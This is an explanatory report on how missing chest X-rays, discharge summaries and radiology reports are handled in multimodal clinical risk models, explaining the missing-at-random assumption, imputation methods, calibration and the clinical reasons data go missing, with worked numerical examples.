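# Bias from imputing missing clinical data modalities under the missing-at-random assumption

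## Missing modalities in clinical records and how models handle them

Hospitals keep several kinds of patient data, called modalities: coded diagnoses and laboratory values, chest X-rays, discharge summaries, and radiology reports. A multimodal medical model uses machine learning to combine two or more modalities and predict something about the patient, such as the risk of dying in hospital or being readmitted within a month. Many patients lack at least one of the modalities that such a model takes as input. A common remedy is imputation, which replaces the missing data with a substitute so that the model can run. The substitute may be an average, the most frequent value, a zero, or an estimate computed from the patient's other data. Imputation usually assumes that the recorded data account for why the other data are missing, an assumption known as missing at random (MAR). If that assumption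 is false, and sometimes even if it is true, the predicted risks can be systematically too high or too low.

### From record and X-ray to predicted risk

*MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) describes a model that uses a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. One input is a set of 17 variables from the structured record (the coded and numerical part of the health record), such as heart rate, blood pressure and coma-scale scores, sampled every two hours. The other is the last chest X-ray from the same stay.

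Each input goes through its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into a fixed-length list of numbers called a latent representation. The record encoder processes the two-hourly measurements in order and outputs 256 numbers. The X-ray encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 numbers, which a further layer reduces to 256 so that both lists have the same length. The individual numbers need not have a clinical meaning, but together they contain the information that the encoder learned to extract for prediction.

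Fusion is the step that combines the latent representations. In MedFuse a third network takes the record's list first and the X-ray's list second, and a final layer converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk. In symbols, with $f$ for the encoders and the fusion network, $\phi$ for the layer that shortens the X-ray's list and $g$ for the final layer:

$$\hat p = g\big(f_{\text{fusion}}[\,f_{\text{record}}(x_{\text{record}}),\ \phi(f_{\text{X-ray}}(x_{\text{X-ray}}))\,]\big)$$

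Most models use a plainer kind of fusion. Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine*, reviewed 432 papers and found that 79% fused latent representations in the middle of the network. Of those, 69% joined the representations end to end. A network built to take 512 numbers, 256 from the record and 256 from the X-ray, cannot run without all of them, so if the patient has no X-ray, something else has to fill those 256 places.

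### Missing values and missing modalities

A missing value is a gap in a modality that is otherwise present, such as an hour without a temperature reading in a patient's structured record. These gaps are common. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepared hourly intensive-care records for the CareBench benchmark. Heart rate is missing from these records about 5% of the time, and temperature about 72%. They filled gaps by carrying earlier measurements forward and using medians, and kept extra columns marking which values were measured.

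A missing modality leaves a larger gap than a missing value. If a patient has had no X-ray during the current stay, there is no earlier image to carry forward, and the model has no input for that modality's latent representation. The distinction can be unclear, though. To test its model on a database made up mostly of structured data, *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) sorted the variables into ten groups, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and counted a group as a missing modality when more than 80% of its entries were blank. Results from such a test concern many missing values at once and may not apply to absent images or notes.

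During training, missing modalities determine which patients a model can learn from and what replaces the missing data. During clinical use, they affect predictions for individual patients. The extent of missing data can differ between the two stages. For example, a team that trains only on patients with every modality has no gaps in its training data, but the model may encounter many in clinical use.

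### The datasets, and how common absence is

Much of the research on missing X-rays and notes relies on data from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Its public database, MIMIC-IV, holds diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and vital signs. The version described by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, with 94,458 intensive-care stays. Earlier versions are smaller, so studies of MIMIC-IV do not all start from the same patients.

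Two companion datasets supply the text and the images. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries, which describe why a patient was admitted and what happened next, and 2,321,355 radiology reports. The reports cover CT, MRI and ultrasound as well as X-rays, so a patient can easily have a report and no chest X-ray. The *MIMIC Chest X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) Database* contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations. According to the MIMIC-IV documentation, the X-ray collection covers only 2011 to 2016 and only patients admitted to the emergency department. A patient treated in 2019 may therefore have had several X-rays but appear in the linked data as having none.

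The *eICU Collaborative Research Database* is broader but shallower, covering more than 200,000 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, mostly as structured data. Liang and colleagues divided this database into ten groups. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is a research study whose volunteers have brain scans and assessments on a set schedule. Schouten and colleagues found it in 44 papers on the nervous system, more than any other dataset in that field. A scan missing from ADNI is likely to have different causes than an X-ray missing in intensive care.

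Few records in the MIMIC data include every modality. *Learning Missing Modal Electronic Health Records with Unified Multi-modal Data Embedding* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports rates for a third intensive-care cohort, which the table lists alongside those for the other two.

| Study | Cohort | Share with each modality |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 26,947 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours | Chest X-ray: 7,149 stays (26.5%) |
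| Hayat and colleagues | 42,628 intensive-care training samples | Chest X-ray: 7,756 samples (18.2%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 42,813 intensive-care cases | Chest X-ray: 21–27%, depending on outcome and data split; emergency-department complaint text: 48–56% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20,000 adults discharged alive from a first admission | Discharge summary: 64.9%; radiology report: 64.0%; chest X-ray: 6.8%; all four modalities: 6.5% |

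Part of the spread comes from differences in which X-rays the studies counted and which patients they included. Yin and colleagues accepted an X-ray taken from 24 hours before admission to intensive care until 48 hours after it, while Hayat and colleagues accepted one from any point in the stay. Liang and colleagues did not limit their cohort to intensive care, which probably explains much of their very low figure for X-rays.

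A missingness pattern, written R, lists which modalities a patient has, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If the modalities are listed in the order structured record, X-ray, discharge summary and radiology report, R = (1, 0, 1, 1) describes a patient who lacks only the X-ray. Everyone in the cohort of Liang and colleagues has a structured record, so eight patterns are possible, and seven of them occur.

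### Dropping patients, filling gaps, accepting gaps

The simplest way to handle missing modalities is to exclude every patient who lacks any of them. Schouten and colleagues found that 69% of the 432 papers they reviewed did this. Those papers date from 2018 to October 2024 and cover all of medicine, with MIMIC making up only about 5% of the data sources. The 69% therefore reflects research practice and is little evidence of how models used in hospitals handle missing data.

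Excluding records with missing modalities would cut the CareBench cohort from 26,947 stays to 7,149, and that of Liang and colleagues from 20,000 patients to 1,293. In the second cohort, 20.7% of patients with all four modalities returned to hospital within 30 days, against 13.3% of the rest. A model trained only on the first group would learn from patients with a higher readmission rate, and it still could not make predictions for patients missing a modality.

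Imputing missing data keeps every patient in the dataset. The crudest methods fill the gap with the same value for every patient, such as a mean, a mode or zero. Others estimate a value for each patient, for instance from the most similar patients or with a model trained on the complete records. Of the 78 papers in the review that reported any method for handling missing data, 35 used simple rules with no learning. Of these, 29 applied the rules to structured data and only two to images. This is unsurprising, since a mean is a more natural substitute for a sodium level than for a chest X-ray.

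For images and text, newer models therefore tend to use latent-space imputation, which estimates the encoder's representation of the missing modality instead of generating the image or text itself. Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali (2026) use this approach in *GLR-MM*, which represents each of five modalities by 128 numbers. The model estimates a missing modality's representation once from the patient's other modalities and once from similar patients who have that modality, then blends the two estimates using learned weights. To train this part of the model, the researchers removed available modalities and penalised the squared distance between the estimated and true representations.

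The remaining option is to use a model that can run when a modality is missing. If there is no X-ray, MedFuse's fusion network processes a sequence of one list of numbers instead of two. Another option is to train a separate model for each modality and average whatever predictions are available. Schouten and colleagues call this late fusion, and 14% of the papers they reviewed used some form of it. (Yin and colleagues use the same name for concatenating latent representations, which requires both modalities.) Separate models can learn from patients who have only one modality, but they cannot pick up interactions between modalities, such as a shadow on the lung whose meaning depends on whether the patient has a fever.

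Code that fills in a missing modality can look almost identical to code that accepts its absence. The model of Lee and colleagues puts placeholder numbers, such as zeros, where an absent modality would be, then leaves that modality out when it averages the information shared between modalities. Liang and colleagues also insert zeros and then block them from the fusion step. In CareBench, by contrast, models not designed for missing data receive zeros for the X-ray features and process them like any other input, as if they were facts about the patient. A missingness indicator, an extra input recording whether the modality was present, is another way to mark the zero as a placeholder.

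### Measuring error, and three meanings of "bias"

AUROC, one of four measures that recur in this literature, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For scale, Schouten and colleagues reviewed 48 papers that compared multimodal models with single-modality ones and found an average gain of 6.2 percentage points, though few of the papers tested the gain for statistical significance.

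AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags). Random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome rate, so the same score can be good for a rare event and poor for a common one. AUPRC is often more informative than AUROC when few patients have the outcome. Sharma and colleagues, whose cohort had a death rate of 10.4%, trained one version of their model with 10% of modalities hidden at random and another with 50% hidden, then tested both with 50% hidden. AUROC was 0.854 for the first and 0.873 for the second. AUPRC showed a larger gap, at 0.480 and 0.530. This suggests that performance can suffer when the amount of missing data differs between training and use. Because the modalities were hidden at random, the experiment did not test what happens when the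 reasons for missing data differ.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, but a score should be compared with a baseline. In Liang and colleagues' cohort, 13.7% of patients returned within 30 days, and predicting that risk for every patient would score about 0.119. Their full model scored 0.0998.

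A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. AUROC and AUPRC can miss poor calibration. Halving every predicted risk would make well-calibrated predictions far too low, but both scores would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change.

Overall calibration can also hide errors. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have X-rays, and a model predicts an average risk of death of 10% both for them and for the patients without X-rays. If 15% of the patients with X-rays die and 5% of those without do, the average prediction is correct overall but off by five percentage points in each group. Calibration by pattern, which compares predicted and observed risk separately for each missingness pattern, reveals these errors.

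"Bias" here means this kind of systematic error in predicted risk. For patients with pattern r it is

$$b(r) = E[\hat p - Y \mid R = r]$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not. A positive value means that the model overstates the risk of such patients on average. Zero is no guarantee of accuracy for each of them, since errors in opposite directions cancel.

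Statisticians often use "bias" to mean the gap between a coefficient's true value and the value that an estimation method gives on average. A coefficient might describe how strongly blood pressure is associated with death. Someone studying the causes of death needs that number to be right, but a model used only for prediction can get individual coefficients wrong and still produce accurate risks.

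In this report, bias means systematic error in predicted risk. In public debate, it commonly means unfairness between groups of people, which Yin and colleagues measure as the difference between the best-served and worst-served racial groups in AUPRC, calibration error, and the rates of true and false alarms. The two kinds of bias don't always occur together. A model that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount has a systematic error that is equal across groups. A model with perfectly calibrated risks in every group can still miss more of the deaths in one group if that group's records contain less information for distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive.

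## What the missing-at-random assumption says and guarantees

Whether filling in a missing modality biases predicted risks depends partly on why the modality is missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three kinds, using a scheme that grew out of *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). The absence can be unrelated to the patient's data, depend only on data the hospital recorded, or depend on something about the patient that the hospital didn't record.

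### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Let X be everything a complete patient record would contain. For each patient, $X_{obs}$ is the part the hospital has and $X_{mis}$ is the part it lacks. R is again the missingness pattern.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every patient has the same chance of each pattern, whatever their data:

$$P(R \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis}) = P(R)$$

*Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result for reasons unrelated to the patient.

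Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a pattern can vary with the observed data but, given those data, not with the missing values:

$$P(R \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis}) = P(R \mid X_{obs})$$

If a hospital records every patient's oxygen level and uses only that to decide whom to X-ray, the missing X-rays are missing at random (MAR). If the MAR assumption fails, the data are missing not at random (MNAR). For example, a doctor might skip the X-ray because the patient's chest sounds clear through a stethoscope, and not write that down. Whether the X-ray is missing then depends on the state of the lungs, even after accounting for everything in the record.

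Under the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption, whether data are missing can follow a strict rule, as long as the rule uses only recorded information. The name misleads many readers because it suggests that data go missing haphazardly, which is a different assumption called missing completely at random (MCAR).

When researchers train a model on past patients, the recorded information usually includes the outcome, such as whether the patient died. MAR therefore allows whether a modality is missing to depend on the outcome too. This causes problems when the model makes predictions for patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

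### A worked example with oxygen levels

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, some of whom have a lung opacity, a pale patch on a chest X-ray that can be a sign of pneumonia. Doctors X-ray 80% of patients with low oxygen and 10% of patients with normal oxygen. Within each oxygen group, the decision to X-ray doesn't depend on whether the patient has an opacity.

| Oxygen level | Patients | Patients with an opacity | X-rayed | X-rayed, with an opacity | No X-ray | No X-ray, with an opacity |
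|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 150 | 200 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Normal | 750 | 50 | 75 | 5 | 675 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 275 | 125 | 725 | 75 |

These data are MAR, but the X-rays are not missing haphazardly. Doctors X-ray 62.5% of patients with an opacity (125 of 200) and under 19% of those without one (150 of 800). The link between opacities and X-rays disappears only among patients with the same oxygen level.

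The hospital doesn't know how many of the 725 patients without X-rays have an opacity. A fixed fill would give each of them the average for the X-rayed patients, 45% (125 of 275), when only 10% (75 of 725) actually have one. If a model had learned from real X-rays that opacities raise the risk of death, this fill would make it overestimate the risk for patients without X-rays.

Filling in the missing results separately for each oxygen group gives the correct total. Among X-rayed patients, 60% of those with low oxygen have an opacity, as do 5 of the 75 with normal oxygen. Applying those rates to the patients without X-rays gives 30 opacities among the 50 with low oxygen and 45 among the 675 with normal oxygen, for a total of 75.

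Bayes' rule shows why:

$$p(X_{mis} \mid X_{obs}, R) = \frac{P(R \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis})\; p(X_{mis} \mid X_{obs})}{P(R \mid X_{obs})} = p(X_{mis} \mid X_{obs})$$

Under MAR, the two probabilities of R are equal and cancel, so patients with the same observed data have the same distribution of missing values, whatever their missingness pattern. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that this property is equivalent to MAR. It justifies imputing a patient's missing X-ray values from X-rayed patients who have the same observed data. Imputing the average of all X-rayed patients would need an assumption closer to MCAR.

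### Which patterns the definition covers

The usual formula for MAR contains an ambiguity, because $X_{obs}$ itself depends on R: one has to know the pattern to know which values are observed. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, avoid the problem by comparing complete records. Take a pattern r and two possible records, x and x*, that agree on everything that r marks as present. MAR requires that

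$$P(R = r \mid X = x) = P(R = r \mid X = x^*)$$

Under the missing-at-random assumption, two patients with identical structured records, discharge summaries and radiology reports have the same chance of lacking only the X-ray, even if one has pneumonia and the other has clear lungs.

Seaman and colleagues also found that authors use "MAR" for two different conditions. Rubin's definition requires the equality only for the missingness pattern that occurred in the dataset, while most later authors require it for every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed over a dataset in which a variable could have been missing but was complete. Heitjan called the data MAR, but Diggle said they were not, because the chance of observing the variable depended on its value. Both were right, since Heitjan was using Rubin's definition and Diggle the later one. A prediction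 model will be used on new patients with other missingness patterns, so the later definition is the relevant one here.

The term "MCAR" is used no more consistently. Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't contain it, and some authors now apply it to data whose absence depends on fully observed background variables. Under that usage, the oxygen example could count as MCAR.

MAR is less plausible when several modalities can be missing. Molenberghs and colleagues write out the condition for two variables, either of which can be missing. For an X-ray and a radiology report, it means that the chance of having only the report can depend on what the report contains but not on what the X-ray would show. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan because an X-ray is abnormal, and the database contains the CT report but not the X-ray. Which modalities are recorded for the patient then depends on the missing X-ray, so the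 data are MNAR even though the doctor followed an ordinary clinical rule.

### When an analysis can ignore the reasons for absence

Rubin worked out the conditions under which an analyst can estimate a quantity from incomplete data without modelling why the data are incomplete. Let θ stand for the unknown quantities that describe the patients, and ψ for those that describe the missingness process. In the oxygen example, θ includes the two groups' opacity rates, and ψ consists of their X-ray rates, 80% and 10%.

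The likelihood of θ and ψ is the probability of the recorded data if those values were true. Since the missing values are unknown, the calculation has to add up over all the values that they could take:

$$L(\theta, \psi) = \int p(x_{obs}, x_{mis} \mid \theta)\; P(r \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}, \psi)\; dx_{mis}$$

Under MAR, the probability of the pattern is the same for every possible $x_{mis}$, so it can move outside the integral:

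$$L(\theta, \psi) = P(r \mid x_{obs}, \psi)\; p(x_{obs} \mid \theta)$$

The factor containing ψ now multiplies the likelihood of every value of θ by the same amount, so the best-fitting θ is the same whether or not the analyst includes that factor. Statisticians call the missingness process "ignorable" in this case.

This result also requires θ and ψ to be separate, so that knowing one places no limits on the other. A Bayesian analysis needs independent priors for the two. The condition would fail if a hospital set its X-ray rate in proportion to the local rate of pneumonia. The X-ray rate would then be evidence about the pneumonia rate, and ignoring it would lose information.

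If data are missing at random and the models of the missingness and the patients' data have separate parameters, the analysis gives the same answer whether or not it models the missingness. That answer is correct only if the model of the patients' data is also correct.

In the oxygen example, the likelihood method estimates opacity rates of 60% and 6.7% from the X-rayed patients. Weighting these rates by the number of patients with low oxygen (250) and normal oxygen (750) gives an overall rate of 20%. The calculation doesn't use how often patients were X-rayed, but it does use the oxygen levels of patients without X-rays, which help set the weights. Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may misread "ignorability" as permission to disregard the fact that data are missing.

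### Multiple imputation and the outcome

Multiple imputation is a common way to put this theory into practice. Software fits an imputation model to the recorded data and draws a plausible value at random for each gap. It repeats this m times to make m completed datasets, and the analyst runs the same analysis on each. The final estimate is the average of the m results. Its variance combines the average variance within the datasets, W, with the variance between their results, B:

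$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

B is large when the recorded data say little about the missing values, so the method carries that uncertainty into the final result.

The imputation model normally has to include the outcome. To see why, suppose that, among the 250 patients with low oxygen, 30% of those with an opacity die and 10% of those without one die, a true difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 50 patients without X-rays, 11 die, including 9 of the 30 with an opacity and 2 of the 20 without one.

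An imputation model that leaves out deaths gives each of these 50 patients a 60% chance of an opacity. The patients it assigns an opacity therefore die at the same average rate, 22%, as the others. Pooling these 50 patients with the X-rayed patients shrinks the estimated difference in death rates to 16 points. Among the X-rayed patients, 82% of those who died had an opacity, compared with 54% of those who survived. An imputation model that includes deaths uses these rates to assign opacities, on average, to 9 of the 11 patients who died and 21 of the 39 who survived, which recovers the true difference.

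The rule reverses if the method fills each gap with an expected value instead of a random draw. Patients with low oxygen would receive an opacity value of 0.6, between "no" (0) and "yes" (1). Their death rate of 22% lies on the straight line from 10% at 0 to 30% at 1, so they don't change the slope. If the expected value also takes the outcome into account, patients who died receive 0.82 and survivors receive 0.54. Because these values already reflect the outcome, the estimated effect is too large.

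| How the gap is filled | Does the imputation model include deaths? | Estimated difference in death rate (true value: 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | No | 16 |
| Random draw | Yes | 20 |
| Expected value | No | 20 |
| Expected value | Yes | About 25 |

*The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (2023) derives this contrast mathematically. It also cites the case of QRISK, a model that estimates cardiovascular disease risk. QRISK's developers at first used random draws without including the outcome, and other researchers pointed out the error.

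Imputation can use the outcome during training, but a model that predicts death must run before anyone knows whether the patient will die. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, note that some newer methods can do multiple imputation without knowing the outcome, but that many need the original training data or substantial computing power when the model is used. They compared combinations of methods in simulations and in data on lung surgery. If a model will run only on patients with complete data, they recommend multiple imputation for any gaps in the training and validation data. If it will accept patients with gaps, they recommend using the same imputation method in training and validation.

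### What MAR does not guarantee

Recorded data can't show that MAR is true, because MAR concerns values that nobody has seen. They can refute MCAR, as the different X-ray rates of 80% and 10% do here. Among the 750 patients with normal oxygen, 5 had an opacity on X-ray, 70 did not, and 675 had no X-ray. If MAR holds, about 45 of the 675 have an opacity. But perhaps doctors were good at spotting sick patients, and only 9 do. Doctors would then have X-rayed 36% of the patients with an opacity and under 10% of the others. Both possibilities fit the hospital's records equally well. Without any assumption, anywhere from 0 to 725 of all 725 patients without X-rays could have an opacity.

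Molenberghs and colleagues prove the general result by splitting any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data into the distribution of the observed data within each missingness pattern, the frequency of each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the observed data and the pattern. Only the last part distinguishes MNAR from MAR, and the recorded data contain no information about it. Replacing it with the MAR version gives a model that fits the recorded data exactly as well but predicts different missing values. Researchers can still test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result depends on that model being right. Better evidence would have to come from new data, such as X-rays of a random sample of the 675 patients.

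Nor does MAR ensure that every type of patient sometimes gets an X-ray, a separate condition called positivity. If doctors never X-rayed patients with normal oxygen, absence would still depend only on oxygen level, so MAR would hold. But the hospital would have no X-rays from that group to learn from. Applying the 60% rate from the low-oxygen group would produce 450 opacities among 750 patients, when the true number is 50. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM²I*, study missing modalities and state the two conditions together. With C for the variables that determine absence, positivity is

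$$P(R = (1, \ldots, 1) \mid C) > 0$$

so every kind of patient must have some chance of a complete record.

The imputation model can also be wrong. It only has to estimate two rates when there are two oxygen groups, but when oxygen saturation is a percentage, it has to estimate the shape of a curve, mostly from X-rays of sicker patients. Estimating the 256 numbers that represent an X-ray in MedFuse is much harder still, and MAR does not guarantee that a neural network will estimate them correctly.

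Filling in each missing value only once, called single imputation, understates uncertainty even when the imputation model is right. The estimate of 45 opacities among the 675 patients with normal oxygen comes from 5 cases out of 75. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 15%, or roughly 20 to 100 patients. An analysis that treats the filled-in values as real observations ignores this uncertainty. *Comparison of missing data handling methods for variant pathogenicity predictors* points out that even very accurate single imputation makes standard errors too small.

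Complete-case analysis, which drops patients with missing data, can also give biased results under MAR. It is valid in some MAR situations but not in most, according to *Handling missing data in clinical research* (Heymans and Twisk, 2022). In the oxygen example, the X-rayed patients give the correct opacity rate within each oxygen group, but an overall rate of 45% instead of 20%. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) is a little too strict in describing complete-case analysis as unbiased only under MCAR when the aim is to estimate a model's coefficients.

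Analyzing only complete cases can also misrepresent how useful a modality is. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with two yes-or-no inputs and an outcome that was "yes" if either input was. They hid the second input and the outcome in 80% of cases where the first input was "yes" and in 20% of the others, which is MAR. In the full data, each input alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.83 for the first and 0.84 for the second. In the complete cases, the first input's AUROC fell to 0.66 and the second's rose to 0.93. Giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were less likely to be complete brought both AUROCs back to within 0.01 of their full-data values.

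### Why recording more variables can help

MAR depends on what the hospital records as well as on what its doctors do. If doctors still used oxygen levels to decide whom to X-ray but the hospital didn't record those levels, the data would be MNAR, because nothing in the record would explain why patients with opacities had so many more X-rays. Adding oxygen levels to the record would make the same data MAR.

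Statisticians therefore often add auxiliary variables to the imputation model. Guidance on clinical trials from Marie Curie (2022), a British end-of-life charity, describes these as variables that are associated with missing data but are not part of the main statistical model. For a missing X-ray, useful candidates might include the patient's main complaint on arrival, the ward, the time of day and earlier diagnoses, since these could capture more of the doctor's reasons and leave fewer unrecorded.

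But extra variables make positivity harder to satisfy. Only 75 patients with normal oxygen had an X-ray. Seven more yes-or-no variables would divide them into 128 possible types, so many types would have no X-rayed patient, and the imputation model would have to extrapolate for them. A variable also has to be available when the model makes its prediction. A diagnosis entered at discharge might help explain why an X-ray is missing, but the model can't use it to impute the X-ray on the patient's first day.

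### Estimating coefficients and predicting risks

Statisticians developed most of the theory above to estimate coefficients. Tsvetanova and colleagues point out that clinical prediction doesn't always require accurate coefficients. A prediction model can also use the missingness pattern itself as a predictor, if missing data are a sign of illness.

Catoire and colleagues separate two risks that a model could try to predict:

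$$P(Y \mid X_{obs}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid X_{obs}, R)$$

A model can estimate a patient's risk from the observed values alone, or it can also use which values are missing. For example, a model might predict brain injury after an accident from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to say which drugs they take, so a missing answer indicates a higher risk of injury.

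For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 accident patients have a brain injury, and that half of them and 95% of the other patients can name the drugs they take. Of the 95 patients who can't, 50 have a brain injury, so the risk in this group is 53%. A model that ignores the missingness pattern and has no other information about these patients can do no better than assign them the overall risk of 10%.

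These data are MAR if the training records include the diagnosis and, given the diagnosis, the ability to answer doesn't depend on the drugs. Multiple imputation could then estimate the coefficients without bias, but the predicted risk for patients who can't answer would still be 43 percentage points too low. MAR therefore doesn't ensure that predictions are calibrated within each pattern of missing data. That would also require the outcome to be unrelated to the pattern among patients with the same observed values.

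MAR isn't always necessary for good prediction. Each patient's missingness pattern is known, so a model can learn the risk for each pattern directly from patients who have it. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, show that models fitted separately to each pattern retain their predictive accuracy when data are not MAR. Other theorems extend this result to some sufficiently flexible models trained on crudely imputed data.

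Catoire and colleagues compared the approaches in simulations with two predictors, one of which was sometimes missing. They tested five missingness mechanisms and generated 701 pairs of training and test datasets for each, with up to 70% of the values missing. Multiple imputation without missingness indicators came very close to the best possible predictions under the two MAR mechanisms. Under two of the three MNAR mechanisms, it did not accurately estimate either of the risks that a model might aim for. Separate models for each missingness pattern, and multiple imputation with indicators, came close to the best possible predictions under all five mechanisms. The simulations used linear models and simple numerical data, so they are more useful for illustrating the theory than for predicting results with X-rays and notes.

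These results suggest that the distinction between MCAR and MAR can matter for prediction, contrary to Sarle's often-repeated remark that it is "important for estimation but not prediction". Why data are missing matters less for a model that learns from the missingness pattern, but it still matters for one that relies on multiple imputation alone.

A model that uses the missingness pattern can become inaccurate when the reasons for missing data change, which is called a missingness shift. If the accident hospital started to get drug lists from pharmacies, a list would be missing only when a pharmacy's computer was down, and a missing list would no longer be evidence of a brain injury. A model that had learned to predict a 53% risk for patients without a list would then be far too high, because their actual risk would be the 10% predicted by a model that doesn't use the pattern.

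## Why X-rays, notes and reports are absent

An X-ray may be missing because nobody took it, which usually reflects a decision about the patient. It may also have been taken but never reached the dataset, perhaps only because of how researchers assembled the data. The model receives the same blank input in both cases. Notes and radiology reports can be missing for the same reasons. Whether the missing data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR depends on why they are missing and how much of that cause the record contains.

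### Suspicion and severity

Doctors order a test when they expect to learn something from it. Choi and colleagues call this the modality's perceived informativeness, and list it with cost and hardware failure as a reason the available modalities vary. Missing X-rays are MAR if doctors decide from recorded signs alone, and usually MNAR if unwritten impressions of the patient also influence the decision.

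Long before the current multimodal models, researchers noticed that test orders carry information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had a laboratory test, whatever its result, was associated with survival three years later for 233 of 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests typical of routine check-ups. A missing test can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on the test.

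The timing of a test also predicted survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm survived more often even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%), presumably because doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night. For 174 tests, the result or the timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and in 118 of these the timing was a better predictor than the result.

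Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, each with demographics and one kind of test. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect of the hour. They suggest that a 4 am order reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, which the record usually doesn't contain in any other form. That would make missing tests MNAR. But they didn't check whether a full record, with diagnoses, drugs and notes, would explain the rest of the effect.

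Severity is easier to record than intuition. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic by the grade of overall health that anaesthetists assign before surgery. Severely ill patients (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). If a dataset includes this grade, absence that depends only on the grade is MAR.

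Sicker patients do not always have more data. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* that the Alzheimer's study ADNI often lacks brain scans for people with advanced dementia because of limits on who could enrol.

### Cost, refusal, equipment and paperwork

The same cause can fall under different labels in different datasets. The table gives the conditions for each.

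| Cause of absence | MCAR or MAR if | MNAR if |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's suspicion | It rests on recorded signs | It rests on unrecorded signs related to what the modality would show |
| Severity | The record measures severity well | The record misses part of it |
| Cost and access | Recorded insurance, address or hospital accounts for it | Unrecorded hardship also affects the disease |
| Refusal | It depends on recorded traits, such as age or memory scores | Patients decline because of symptoms that nobody recorded |
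| Equipment failure | It strikes regardless of the patient's condition (MCAR) or varies by recorded ward (MAR) | It mostly affects patients with an unrecorded condition that also shows on the image |
| Documentation habits | They follow the ward, length of stay or other recorded facts | Staff write less when they have found less |
| Dataset linkage | Coverage depends on recorded dates and visits | Coverage depends on unrecorded care related to the missing content |

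Distance is one barrier to access. Agniel and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from a treatment centre were screened less and had worse outcomes. A hospital that has its patients' addresses could account for distance, but researchers using a public copy of the data without addresses could not. The same data can therefore be MAR for the hospital and MNAR for those researchers.

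Some PET brain scans in ADNI are missing because participants declined them. The study's first phase assigned participants to the scans at random, which alone would have made the missing scans MCAR. But Choi and colleagues note that cognitive function and a family history of Alzheimer's disease influenced who took part. If these two factors explain every refusal, the missing scans are MAR, since a study of this kind can record both. If some people declined because they had noticed early symptoms that the tests missed, the missing scans are MNAR.

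Equipment failure produces MCAR data when, for example, a server loses a random batch of files. A broken portable X-ray machine is different, because hospitals use these machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Portable images make up about a third of the collection described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). If the portable machines failed for a week, the missing X-rays would belong mostly to the sickest patients.

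Documentation depends on rules and incentives as well as on patients' health. Agniel and colleagues mention research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. Discharge summaries may follow similar rules. If a hospital asked for a full summary only after stays of more than two days, the missing summaries would be MAR, because the record includes the length of stay.

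The definitions apply less easily to notes than to X-rays. A patient's lungs look a certain way whether or not anyone X-rays them, so a missing X-ray has a definite missing value. An unwritten discharge summary has no content, so asking whether its absence depends on its content means imagining what a doctor would have written.

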